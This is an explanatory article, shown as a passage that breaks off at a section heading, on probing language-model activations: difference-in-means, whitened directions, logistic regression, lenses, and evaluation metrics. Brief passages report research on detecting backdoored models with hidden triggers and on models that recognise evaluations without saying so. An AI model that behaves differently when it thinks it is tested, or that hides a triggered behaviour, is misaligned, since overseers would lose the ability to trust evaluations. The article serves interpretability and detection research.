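# Comparing probes and lenses on the same model activations

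## What is measured when a model's activations are read

A large language model turns text into numbers, transforms those numbers in many steps, and then predicts the next piece of text. Anyone who can run the model on their own machine can also record the intermediate numbers. Researchers do this to learn what information the model holds about its input before it produces an answer, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, or whether the model has classified a prompt as a test.

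People can't interpret the recorded numbers by looking at them, so each study needs a readout, a rule that turns the numbers into a score or a list of words without changing the model. Difference-in-means builds this rule from the difference between two class averages, a logistic-regression probe is a small classifier fitted to labelled examples, and a lens translates the numbers into words from the model's vocabulary. Researchers who apply these tools to the same model sometimes reach different conclusions about its knowledge or abilities, and how they combine and summarise the scores can also affect their conclusions.

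### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector at each token position as the residual stream. It is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far; each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

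$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here *h* is the stream, and *h′* is the stream just after the attention step. Attn is the attention part of the layer, which moves information between token positions. MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately.

An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one token position. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A model with 50 layers produces 5,000 activations for a prompt of 100 tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by an output matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each vocabulary token a score, and the highest scores belong to the model's most likely next tokens.

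The individual entries of an activation don't necessarily mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. For this reason, readouts mostly use directions. A direction is a vector with the same number of entries as the activation, and the activation's score is the inner product of the two, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For example, the activation (0.5, −1, 2) and the direction (2, 1, 1) give a score of 1 − 1 + 2 = 2.

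The word "probe" for this sort of classifier comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio fitted a probe to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice itself to 2015 studies of word vectors.

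### One sentence, from text to number

The unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", because its subject is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. Its label is "plural". *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 320 simple prompts of this kind to find out when a model acquires the information it needs for the right verb. One of the models studied was Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public copies saved at many stages of its training.

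Reading an activation requires choosing an extraction point, which is a token position and a layer. For example, He and colleagues used the last token, "cabinet", after the final layer, because the model computes its next word from that activation. At "keys", a readout could succeed by identifying the word itself. At the opening "The", it could only be a guess, because positions in this kind of model receive no information from later ones.

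The researchers then used logistic regression as the readout. They fitted it to the activations of labelled prompts to find a direction along which plural subjects score high and singular subjects low.

He and colleagues then scored prompts they had not used for fitting. How they divided the prompts matters as much as the classifier does. If "The keys to the cabinet" were a fitting example and "The keys to the drawer" a test case, a probe could classify the test case correctly by memorising that "keys" goes with "plural". They kept prompts that share a noun on the same side of the split, so the direction had to work on nouns that were absent from the fitting examples.

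Aggregation is trivial in this example because each prompt has one activation, so there is nothing to combine except the verdicts on separate prompts. But a monitor that covers a longer text, such as a whole conversation, produces a score at every token, and perhaps at every layer too. Someone then has to decide whether to average the scores, take the highest or keep only the last.

He and colleagues report the probe's accuracy, which comes close to 100% by training step 512, about 0.4% of the way through training. Half of the prompts have plural subjects, so guessing would give 50%, but the accuracy needs other comparisons too. Belinkov asks how to interpret a probing score of 87.8 without anything to compare it with. Even an untrained network can give a probe good results. When Alain and Bengio probed a digit-recognition network before training, its random layers cut the probe's error from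 8% to 2%. He and colleagues therefore also ran their probe on the untrained model, on the prompt's tokens without the model, and on random numbers. The token and random-number probes stayed near chance, and across their main tasks, probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed below 56%.

### Four ways to summarise the scores

Suppose a readout gives three plural prompts the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three singular prompts the scores 0.8, −0.2 and −1.0. Plural is the positive class. The experimenter sets a threshold and classifies every prompt that scores above it as plural. A threshold of 0.5 gives two true positives (TP), one false positive (FP, the singular prompt at 0.8), two true negatives (TN) and one false negative (FN, the plural prompt at 0.3).

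| Metric | Formula | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 4/6 = 67% | 5/6 = 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP/(TP + FN) + TN/(TN + FP)] | 67% | 83% |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1/3 = 33% | 0/3 = 0% |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the readout gets right. Balanced accuracy is the average of that share within each of the two classes. The two measures are equal in the table because the classes are the same size. With 90 negatives and 10 positives, a readout that never flags anything reaches 90% accuracy but 50% balanced accuracy. *Metrics and scoring*, in the scikit-learn manual, recommends balanced accuracy because it drops to chance when a classifier's accuracy comes only from exploiting the larger class. The false-alarm rate is the share of negative cases that the readout flags, and it matters most when negatives make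 up the bulk of cases in everyday use.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, describes AUROC as the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) counts ties as one half.

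By hand, this means comparing every positive with every negative, nine pairs in all. The positive scores 2.1 and 1.4 exceed all three negatives, while 0.3 exceeds −0.2 and −1.0 but not 0.8. The positive is therefore higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. A value of 1 would mean that some threshold separates the classes completely, and 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 means that the readout ranks the cases backwards, so reversing its sign would make it useful.

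AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all six scores leaves the AUROC at 0.89, but at the old threshold of 0.5 the readout now flags everything, with 50% accuracy and a 100% false-alarm rate. A high AUROC therefore shows that a good threshold may exist, but not that anyone has found it. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, expect metrics to disagree in this way because their formulas differ, even when they are computed from the same predictions.

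### Encoded, expressed, used

Saying that a model "can" do something could mean any of three claims, which need different evidence. People often say it because the model scored well on held-out prompts.

Information is encoded in the activations if a readout can recover it. The evidence for this is performance on held-out cases that is clearly above what the controls achieve, which is the kind of evidence He and colleagues collected. They call such information "available". It is safer to infer that a property is present from a high score than to infer that it is absent from a low one. Barez and colleagues warn against the second inference because the probe may be too weak to extract the property. A high score can also mislead if the probe is very flexible, since it can memorise its fitting examples and the result may then be wrongly attributed to the model.

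Information is expressed if it shows in the model's own output. No probe is needed to establish this; one looks at what the model produces. For the cabinet sentence, the test is whether "are" gets a higher output score than "is", that is, whether

$$h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}}) > 0$$

where *h* is the final activation and each *w* is that word's row in the output matrix. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, with the probe nearly perfect, the output was still at chance. The smaller Pythia-1B supplied a neater case. He and colleagues took one activation from step 1,000 and decoded it twice. The output matrix of that step favoured "is", and the matrix from the end of training favoured "are". The information was there in both cases, and the model's own output rule did not yet bring it out.

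The formula is an inner product with a direction, so if a model reliably prefers the right verb, a linear readout of the final activation must exist, namely the one the model applies. Such a readout can also exist when the model does not reliably prefer the right verb, as at step 512.

What counts as expression also depends on which output the researcher collects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When testers asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified it as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without being asked 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

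A model uses information if its behaviour depends on it. Neither a probe score nor an output score can establish this, so the evidence has to come from an intervention. Researchers remove the component of the activation that lies along the probe's direction, replace it with the corresponding component from another prompt, or add the direction to the activation (steering), and then check whether behaviour changes. If erasing the plural direction left the model choosing "is" as often as "are", while erasing a random direction did not make its verb choices less accurate, that would be good evidence of use. An activation can easily contain information that no later part of the model uses, such as a leftover from an earlier step of the computation. Belinkov describes experiments in which erasing properties that probes recovered very well did not necessarily harm the model's word prediction much.

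Some purposes need only the weakest claim. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears. A difference-in-means direction picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. That is enough for an alarm, whether or not the model uses that direction. Explaining why the model misbehaves requires an intervention.

### Why the data have to be the same

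Belinkov expresses a probing result as a function of the probe, the model, the data that trained the model, and the data used to fit and test the probe. If one team reports an AUROC of 0.95 for logistic regression and another reports 0.85 for a lens, the gap may come from the readouts, but it may equally come from easier prompts, a better layer, cleaner labels, or a split that leaked answers. A comparison isolates the effect of the readout only when both readouts use the same recorded activations, labels, and split between fitting and test cases.

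Shared test cases also allow a prompt-by-prompt comparison. Two readouts that each get 80 of 100 cases right may fail on the same 20 prompts or on two separate sets of 20. Their accuracy is the same either way, but if they fail on separate sets, they are picking up different things.

Donnelly and colleagues come close to this design. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, which gave them a label for every response. They used this one label to test ten linear probes, 22 readouts based on the Jacobian lens, and a set of "activation oracles", copies of the original model trained to answer questions about an activation. They applied all of these methods to activations recorded from the trained model before the sign appeared, and none recovered the label reliably.

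Even in this experiment, the researchers chose layers differently for each method. They selected a layer for each probe using separate labelled data, averaged the lens scores over layers 24 to 58, and gave the oracles activations from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the model. A gap between a probe and a lens would therefore reflect how the layers were chosen as well as the readout method. Some inequality is hard to avoid because a lens needs no labelled examples, so it has no fitting set to match with the probe's.

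Two published results may differ in any of the following, and each can move the number:

- the prompts, and where their labels come from (the dataset of origin, another model's judgement, or the behaviour of the model under study)
- the framing pair, when a direction comes from subtracting the activations of two wordings such as "this is a test" and "this is a real user"
- the model, and the stage of training at which someone saved it
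- the token position and the layer, and whether the researchers picked the layer before or after seeing the test scores
- the readout itself, including any penalty on large weights and any rescaling of the activations
- the division into fitting and test cases, and what the two sides have in common
- the rule for combining scores over tokens, layers, prompts or models
- the metric and, where it needs a threshold, the data that set the threshold
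- the baseline: chance, the larger class, shuffled labels, an untrained model, or the text alone

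## How difference-in-means and logistic regression choose a direction

Difference-in-means, its whitened version and logistic regression each produce a direction *w* and a threshold *t*, and classify an activation *h* as positive when *w · h* is greater than *t*. They differ in how they calculate *w* and *t* from labelled activations. On the same data, one method can separate two classes almost perfectly while another misclassifies one case in six.

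As a made-up example, suppose that an activation has only two entries. There are equal numbers of negative and positive cases, with means (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Each class follows a Gaussian distribution in which both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so a case whose first entry is high for its class usually has a high second entry too. Each class therefore forms a narrow cloud stretched along the diagonal.

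### The three formulas

Write μ₁ for the average activation of the positive class, μ₀ for that of the negative class, and Δ for μ₁ − μ₀. Difference-in-means uses Δ itself as the direction and usually puts the threshold halfway between the two class averages:

$$w = \Delta, \qquad t = w \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

In the example, *w* is (2, 0) and *t* is 0. Multiplying *w* and *t* by the same positive number doesn't change any classification, so (1, 0) is the same readout. It depends only on the first entry.

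The whitened version also uses the within-class covariance Σ. This is a square table of numbers with one row and one column for each entry of the activation. Its diagonal holds the variances, and the other cells record how far two entries rise and fall together around their class average. In the example, the diagonal cells are 1 and the other two are 0.9. The direction and threshold are

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta, \qquad t = w \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1 + \mu_0) + \log\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

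where π is the share of positive cases. The logarithm is zero when the classes are the same size. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain the name: multiplying by Σ⁻¹ has the same effect as first stretching and squeezing the space until each class forms a round cloud, and then taking the difference in means there.

Logistic regression has no closed formula. It searches for the *w* and the intercept *b* that minimise a total cost, which Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, write as

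$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-s_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here *s* is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The sum is the cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the wrong class a high probability. The last term, called a ridge penalty, penalizes large weights, and λ sets its strength. The threshold is −*b*, the score at which the predicted probability of the positive class is 50%.

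### Working through the example

When the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, AUROC depends only on how far apart the two average scores are compared with that spread:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\Delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma\,w}}\right)$$

For difference-in-means, the two classes' average scores are 2 apart and the within-class variance is 1, so the AUROC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

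For the whitened version, Σ⁻¹Δ is about (10.5, −9.5), which is the same direction as (1, −0.9). Along (1, −0.9), the average scores are still 2 apart because both class means have 0 as their second entry, but the variance within each class falls to 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.81 = 0.19. The separation between the classes therefore rises from 2 to 4.6 within-class standard deviations, the AUROC rises to 0.999, and accuracy with the halfway threshold rises from 84% to 99%.

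This gain comes from the second entry, even though that entry has the same distribution in both classes and so has an AUROC of 0.5 by itself. It is correlated with the noise in the first entry, so the whitened readout can use it to estimate that noise and subtract it. Take the activation (0.5, 1.2). Difference-in-means classifies it as positive because 0.5 is above 0. But when the second entry is 1.2, the first is probably about 1.1 above its class average, so a first entry of 0.5 fits the negative class much better. The whitened score is 0.5 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.58, and the odds in favour of the negative class are about 450 to 1.

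If we apply both directions to new data with the same class means and variances but a correlation of −0.9, difference-in-means still has an AUROC of 0.92 because it never used the second entry. The whitened direction now adds noise instead of removing it, so its within-class variance rises from 0.19 to 3.43 and its AUROC falls to about 0.78.

A change like this is plausible in text. Long passages might tend to be formal in news articles and informal in forum posts, even if the model represents the concept of interest the same way in both. The whitened direction is the better choice if the correlations in the fitting data persist in the data the readout is later used on. If they reverse, it can do much worse than the difference-in-means direction.

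### Why logistic regression agrees with the whitened direction

Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the positive class are a linear function of the activation. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, this assumption is exactly true. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are the log of the ratio of the two class densities, plus the log of the ratio of the class sizes:

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_1)+\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

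Expanding the brackets gives the term *h*ᵀΣ⁻¹*h* twice, once with each sign, so it cancels. What remains is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid h)}{P(\text{negative}\mid h)} = (\Sigma^{-1}\Delta)\cdot h \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_1+\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta \;+\; \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The expression has the same weights as the whitened version, and setting it to zero gives that version's threshold. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so logistic regression with unlimited data and no penalty finds the same direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language*, add that under these conditions no other score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC.

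The cancellation fails if the two classes have different covariances. The best boundary is then curved, and the two methods can choose different straight approximations to it. They can also differ if the classes are not Gaussian. In *Fast high-dimensional mean testing via logistic regression*, Das, Das and Dutta (2026) prove, without assuming Gaussian classes, that the ideal logistic weights are zero if and only if the two class means are equal. If a model represented a concept only through the spread of its activations, with the same average for both classes, none of the three methods would find it, however much data they had.

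### A heavy penalty restores the mean difference

The simplest way to fit logistic regression is gradient descent: start with all weights at zero and repeatedly move them in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. At zero the classifier gives every example a probability of 50%. Each positive example then pulls the weights towards its own activation with strength ½, and each negative example pushes them away with the same strength. With balanced classes, the average of these pulls is

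$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)h_i = \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where *y* is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The first step therefore points exactly along the difference in means. The penalty doesn't affect it, because the penalty's own pull is zero when the weights are zero.

In the example, a first gradient descent step of size 1 takes the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0). The correlations affect the weights only from the second step. The examples that the classifier gets wrong are then no longer a balanced sample of each cloud, and they move the second weight to about −0.1. Further steps continue towards the direction (1, −0.9). Stopping early would leave the direction closer to the mean difference.

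A heavy penalty has a similar effect even when the fit runs to the end, whatever the fitting method. At the minimum, the pull of the examples and the pull of the penalty are equal and opposite:

$$\lambda w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\,h_i$$

where *p* is the predicted probability. As λ grows, *w* has to shrink, so all the predictions approach 50% again and the right-hand side approaches ¼Δ. The weights become tiny, approximately Δ/(4λ), but AUROC doesn't depend on their length.

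When the classes differ in size, a free, unpenalised intercept absorbs the difference, and the limit is π(1 − π)Δ, which still points along the mean difference. If the intercept is fixed at zero and the activations are not centred, then with nine positive examples for every negative one the limit points mainly towards the average positive activation.

For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, the directions between the two extremes also follow a simple formula. A standard identity for Gaussian averages (Stein's lemma) turns the right-hand side of the balance equation into *c*Δ − *s*Σ*w*, where *c* is a positive number and *s* is the average slope of the logistic curve at the examples' scores. Solving for *w* gives

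$$w \;\propto\; \left(\Sigma+\frac{\lambda}{s}I\right)^{-1}\Delta$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Penalised logistic regression with unlimited data therefore gives the same direction as whitening with an extra constant added to every variance. The slope *s* is never more than ¼, so the added constant is at least 4λ. Sadeghi and Becker study this family of directions, which runs from the whitened direction to the plain mean difference. In the example it gives:

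| Constant added to each variance | Direction | AUROC, correlation 0.9 | AUROC, correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (whitened) | (1, −0.9) | 0.999 | 0.78 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.988 | 0.84 |
| 9 | (1, −0.09) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| very large (difference-in-means) | (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A constant of 1 lowers AUROC by about 0.01 on data like the fitting data and raises it by 0.06 when the correlation reverses. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that the added constant makes the variances along the widest and narrowest directions of the activation cloud more alike, which usually brings the whitened direction closer to the mean difference. In the example, a constant of 1 reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest variance from 19 to 2.6, and the angle between the whitened direction and the mean difference from 42° to 24°.

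The same constant can have a large effect in one model and a negligible effect in another. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average within-class variance per dimension is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it, so they express the constant as a multiple of that average. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, uses a fixed constant of 10⁻⁶ in its whitened readout. That would be about a ten-thousandth of the average variance in the LLaMA model and less than a billionth in the Gemma model, based on Sadeghi and Becker's figures.

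Rescaling the activations also changes the direction that logistic regression approaches as the penalty grows. Gao and colleagues divide each entry by its standard deviation before fitting, then convert the weights back to the original scale. The heavy-penalty limit is then the mean difference with each entry divided by its variance, so an entry that varies widely gets less weight than in plain difference-in-means. Two studies that both use logistic regression with a strong penalty can therefore find different directions if only one of them rescales.

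### The concept's direction and the best separating direction

The whitened direction separates the classes better in the original data, but this doesn't make it the direction in which the model represents the concept. Marks and Tegmark make this argument about truth. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, the two directions are not at right angles, and the unrelated feature varies independently of truth. Scores taken along the truth direction then vary with the unrelated feature too. Logistic regression reduces this effect by tilting its direction away from the unrelated feature, which also tilts it away from the truth direction.

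The worked example has exactly this structure. Its activations are what one would get by adding three parts:

- the concept, which contributes (1, 0) or (−1, 0)
- an unrelated feature along the diagonal (1, 1), with a variance of 1.8
- a little noise, with a variance of 0.1 in every direction

The unrelated feature lies along the diagonal (1, 1), at 45° to the concept's direction. The whitened direction (1, −0.9) is almost perpendicular to the diagonal, so it picks up very little of the feature. It isn't exactly perpendicular because removing the rest of the feature would let in more of the noise. When the correlation changes to −0.9, the feature lies along (1, −1) instead. This is close to the whitened direction, which then picks up nearly all of the feature.

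The difference in means recovers (1, 0) because the unrelated feature has the same average in both classes and cancels in the subtraction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates how a plot along this direction can mislead. It shows two clouds that overlap considerably along the mean difference, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. If both clouds are round and equally wide, the mean difference and the classifier give the same direction.

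Sadeghi and Becker, building on 2014 work by Haufe and colleagues, show that multiplying the whitened direction by the covariance of all the activations, with both classes pooled, gives a vector along the mean difference Δ. In the example, the pooled covariance has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and multiplying it by (1, −0.9) gives (1.19, 0). A good probe's weights cancel noise as well as detect the concept, so a large weight on an entry is not evidence that the entry carries the concept.

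The mean difference has its own weakness, because it includes any feature whose average differs between the classes. Suppose the unrelated feature in the example is, on average, one unit higher in positive cases. The mean difference becomes (2.7, 0.7) and tilts 15° away from the concept's direction. The whitened direction moves by only 2°, because whitening gives little weight to a direction in which each class varies so much. Difference-in-means therefore estimates the concept's own direction well only when the two classes are alike in everything else, which in practice depends on how the dataset was built.

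Marks and Tegmark tried to arrange this through their choice of statements. A model may represent how closely two things, such as Paris and France, are associated. Close association goes with truth in sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", but with falsehood in sentences containing "not". Fitting on both kinds of sentence makes the association roughly cancel, and they found that probes fitted this way generalised better. They used the whitened mean difference when the test statements came from the same dataset as the fitting statements, and the plain mean difference when they came from another. The mean difference generally did better in their intervention experiments, in which they added directions to the model's activations.

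### When there are more dimensions than examples

So far we have assumed that the class means and the covariance are known exactly. In practice, researchers have to estimate them, often from a few hundred examples of activations with thousands of entries. With 320 examples of 4,096 entries each, they would have to estimate 4,096 numbers for the mean difference and about 8.4 million for the covariance.

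After subtracting the class averages, 320 examples can vary in at most 318 independent directions. In the remaining 3,778, the estimated variance is exactly zero. These zeros come from having too few examples and don't show how much the activations really vary. They also leave Σ without an inverse, so the whitened formula can't be used as it stands.

Two repairs are common. The pseudo-inverse inverts the covariance within the 318 directions and discards the rest. The other repair adds a very small constant to every variance. Dividing by a variance of almost zero then gives overwhelming weight to the 3,778 directions in which the examples happened not to vary. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the constant shrinks to zero, the result points along the part of the mean difference that lies outside the examples' within-class variation. This direction is at right angles to the one from the pseudo-inverse,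 although a paper could reasonably describe both as whitened difference-in-means.

A simple case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that the true clouds are perfectly round, so there are no correlations to exploit, and that the class means are 2 standard deviations apart. The approximate AUROC on new data would be:

| Readout | Mean difference known exactly | Mean difference estimated from 320 examples |
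|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Whitened, pseudo-inverse | 0.65 at most | 0.54 at most |
| Whitened, tiny constant | 0.91 | 0.64 |

The pseudo-inverse does badly because 318 random directions contain only about 8% of the squared length of the mean difference. The second column shows that difference-in-means also does worse when there are too few examples. It avoids one source of error by ignoring the covariance, but each of the 4,096 averages is still slightly wrong, and together these errors are larger than the true difference.

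*Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) compares two rules for separating two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance. Fisher's rule is the whitened readout with a pseudo-inverse, and the "independence rule" keeps the variances but sets all the correlations to zero. The paper proves that when the number of dimensions grows much faster than the number of examples, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule over a broad class of problems approaches 50%, the same as guessing. The worst-case error of the independence rule stays below a fixed limit, as long as the logarithm of the number of dimensions is small compared with the number of examples.

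They also calculated how much the independence rule can lose by ignoring the correlations. Let *K* be the ratio between the largest and smallest variance of the cloud in any direction, after rescaling every entry to variance 1. The rule then keeps at least this fraction of the best possible separation:

$$\frac{2\sqrt{K}}{1+K}$$

In the worked example both variances are already 1, so the independence rule is the same as difference-in-means. The cloud's variance is 1.9 along one diagonal and 0.1 along the other, so *K* is 19 and the fraction is 0.44. Difference-in-means achieves exactly this fraction, with a separation of 2 against 4.6. The example is therefore the worst case for clouds of that shape, and difference-in-means would lose less if the mean difference pointed in most other directions. Bickel and Levina mention gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients with a *K* of about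 30, on which the independence rule performed much better than Fisher's rule.

The guarantee disappears if *K* keeps growing. Bickel and Levina give an example where every pair of entries has the same positive correlation. As more entries are added, the cloud keeps getting wider in one direction, and the independence rule's worst-case error also approaches 50%. The theorem also requires class means that can be estimated well in high dimensions, unlike those in the table above.

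Logistic regression doesn't need to invert a covariance, but it also has trouble when there are too few examples for the number of dimensions. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, show that once the number of dimensions exceeds the number of examples by more than two, some direction almost certainly separates the fitting examples perfectly, whether or not the classes differ in any useful way. Without a penalty, the classifier can then keep lowering its loss by increasing the length of its weight vector, so it never reaches a minimum. Its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the two sets of fitting examples. This direction generally differs from both the mean difference and the true whitened direction. With enough dimensions, every fitting example lies on the edge of the gap. If the intercept is free,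 the maximum-margin direction is then the same as the one from whitening with a tiny constant.

The best penalty strength depends on the shape of the clouds. Wang and Thrampoulidis studied a least-squares classifier, which is easier to analyse mathematically than logistic regression and has the same heavy-penalty limit. When no direction of the cloud is much wider than the others, their bound on the error keeps falling as the penalty grows, so the best classifier in the family is the plain average, which is equivalent to difference-in-means for balanced classes. According to *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023), Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues similarly found in *The Role of Regularization in Classification of High-dimensional Noisy Gaussian Mixture* (2020) that the best penalty for two balanced Gaussian clouds is infinite.

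The conclusion changes when one direction has far more variance than all the others. Averaging lets the noise from that direction into the score, while a classifier with a weak penalty can learn to avoid it. In Wang and Thrampoulidis's simulations with 100 examples and 200 dimensions, the error on such data first fell and then rose as the penalty grew. With 30 examples, one dominant direction and several hundred dimensions, no penalty worked best. A few examples are enough to learn a single direction if its variance is large enough, but not to learn millions of small correlations. There is no theoretical reason to expect one penalty to suit every model and dataset, and *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (2015) describes adding a constant to the covariance in classification as merely a heuristic.

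Gao and colleagues choose the penalty by trial. Their method, RAPTOR, fits the probe with several values of λ, keeps the one with the best accuracy on separate validation examples, and then refits. They support it with an analysis of an idealised case in which a hidden "teacher" direction determines the probability of each label. The fitted direction has a part of length α along the teacher and a part of length σ at right angles to it, which is noise from the particular sample. Both depend on λ and on the ratio of examples to dimensions. The cosine between two directions fitted to separate samples is then approximately

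$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the two parts are equally long, each fitted direction is 45° from the teacher and the cosine between the two fits is only 0.5. Real activations are less tidy than this idealised case, but Gao and colleagues found that the ratio of examples to dimensions still predicted accuracy fairly well. They varied the number of examples in 12 combinations of model, dataset and layer, and the median correlation between predicted and measured accuracy was 0.90.

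They also measured stability by refitting 20 times, each time without a random fifth of the examples, and comparing the resulting directions. Averaged over layers, the probe's typical cosine was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a preset one. The mean difference was more stable than the tuned probe. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions fitted to two halves of a dataset. For English text read at the last token, the agreement in one model was 0.86 for the mean difference and 0.52 for logistic regression with a fixed penalty. For Yoruba, it was close to zero for both methods (0.11 and −0.02). A direction must be stable to be reused, but a stable direction isn't necessarily accurate. In the two-dimensional example, enough data would make the mean difference as stable as one likes, but its AUROC would still be 0.92,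 while another direction reaches 0.999.

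## When difference-in-means matches or beats a trained probe

In theory, logistic regression performs better while the correlations in the training data persist, and difference-in-means loses less performance when they change. Several teams have fitted both to the same activations from real language models, and the gaps in performance are usually small. Difference-in-means generally compares best with logistic regression when the test text differs from the training text, though there are clear exceptions.

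### Harder questions and unreliable answers

In the first version of *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) wanted to recover the right answer from a model that outputs a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight open models to mark addition problems as true or false as one of two characters would: Alice, who adds correctly, or Bob, who believes the first digit of every sum is one higher than it is. Given "3 + 29 = 42", the fine-tuned model should output "False" if the prompt mentions Alice and "True" if it mentions Bob.

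They fitted each readout to 4,096 of Alice's easy problems and tested it on 1,024 of Bob's hard ones, using the correct answer as the label for both. In an easy problem the shorter number has at most two digits, and in a hard one it has at least four. Difference-in-means had an average AUROC of 0.81 across the models and three sets of prompt wordings, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression and 0.73 for whitened difference-in-means. It also scored highest in each set. The models' own output reached 0.89 on Alice's hard problems, which is a rough estimate of the best score a readout could reach.

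On Alice's problems, the correct answer and the model's output are nearly always the same, so a readout fitted to them could be tracking either. On Bob's problems, where the two differ, all the supervised readouts tracked the correct answer in the middle layers but often tracked Bob's answer in later layers. Mallen and Belrose evaluated each method at the earliest layer where it came close to its best performance on familiar data. This layer can differ between methods, so part of the 0.07 gap may come from the choice of layer.

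Difference-in-means was slightly worse than logistic regression at the related task of detecting when a model had stopped tracking the truth. Mallen and Belrose combined the probe scores from all layers and measured how far each case lay from Alice's easy problems. The AUROC for telling Bob's hard problems from Alice's was 0.983 with difference-in-means and 0.995 with logistic regression. They suggest that erratic scores on unfamiliar data make those data easier to spot.

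*How well do truth probes generalise?* reports broader experiments, covering eight methods, 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat. This makes about 1,500 probes, each fitted to 400 questions. A probe's score on a new dataset was its accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by any probe fitted to that dataset. A difference-in-means direction generalised best, with an average score of 92.8%. One winner among 1,500 candidates is weak evidence for a method, and most methods had similar averages. The exception was whitened difference-in-means, which did better than the plain version on the dataset it was fitted to and worse on the others. This matches the two-dimensional example with the reversed correlation.

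### Ties on average

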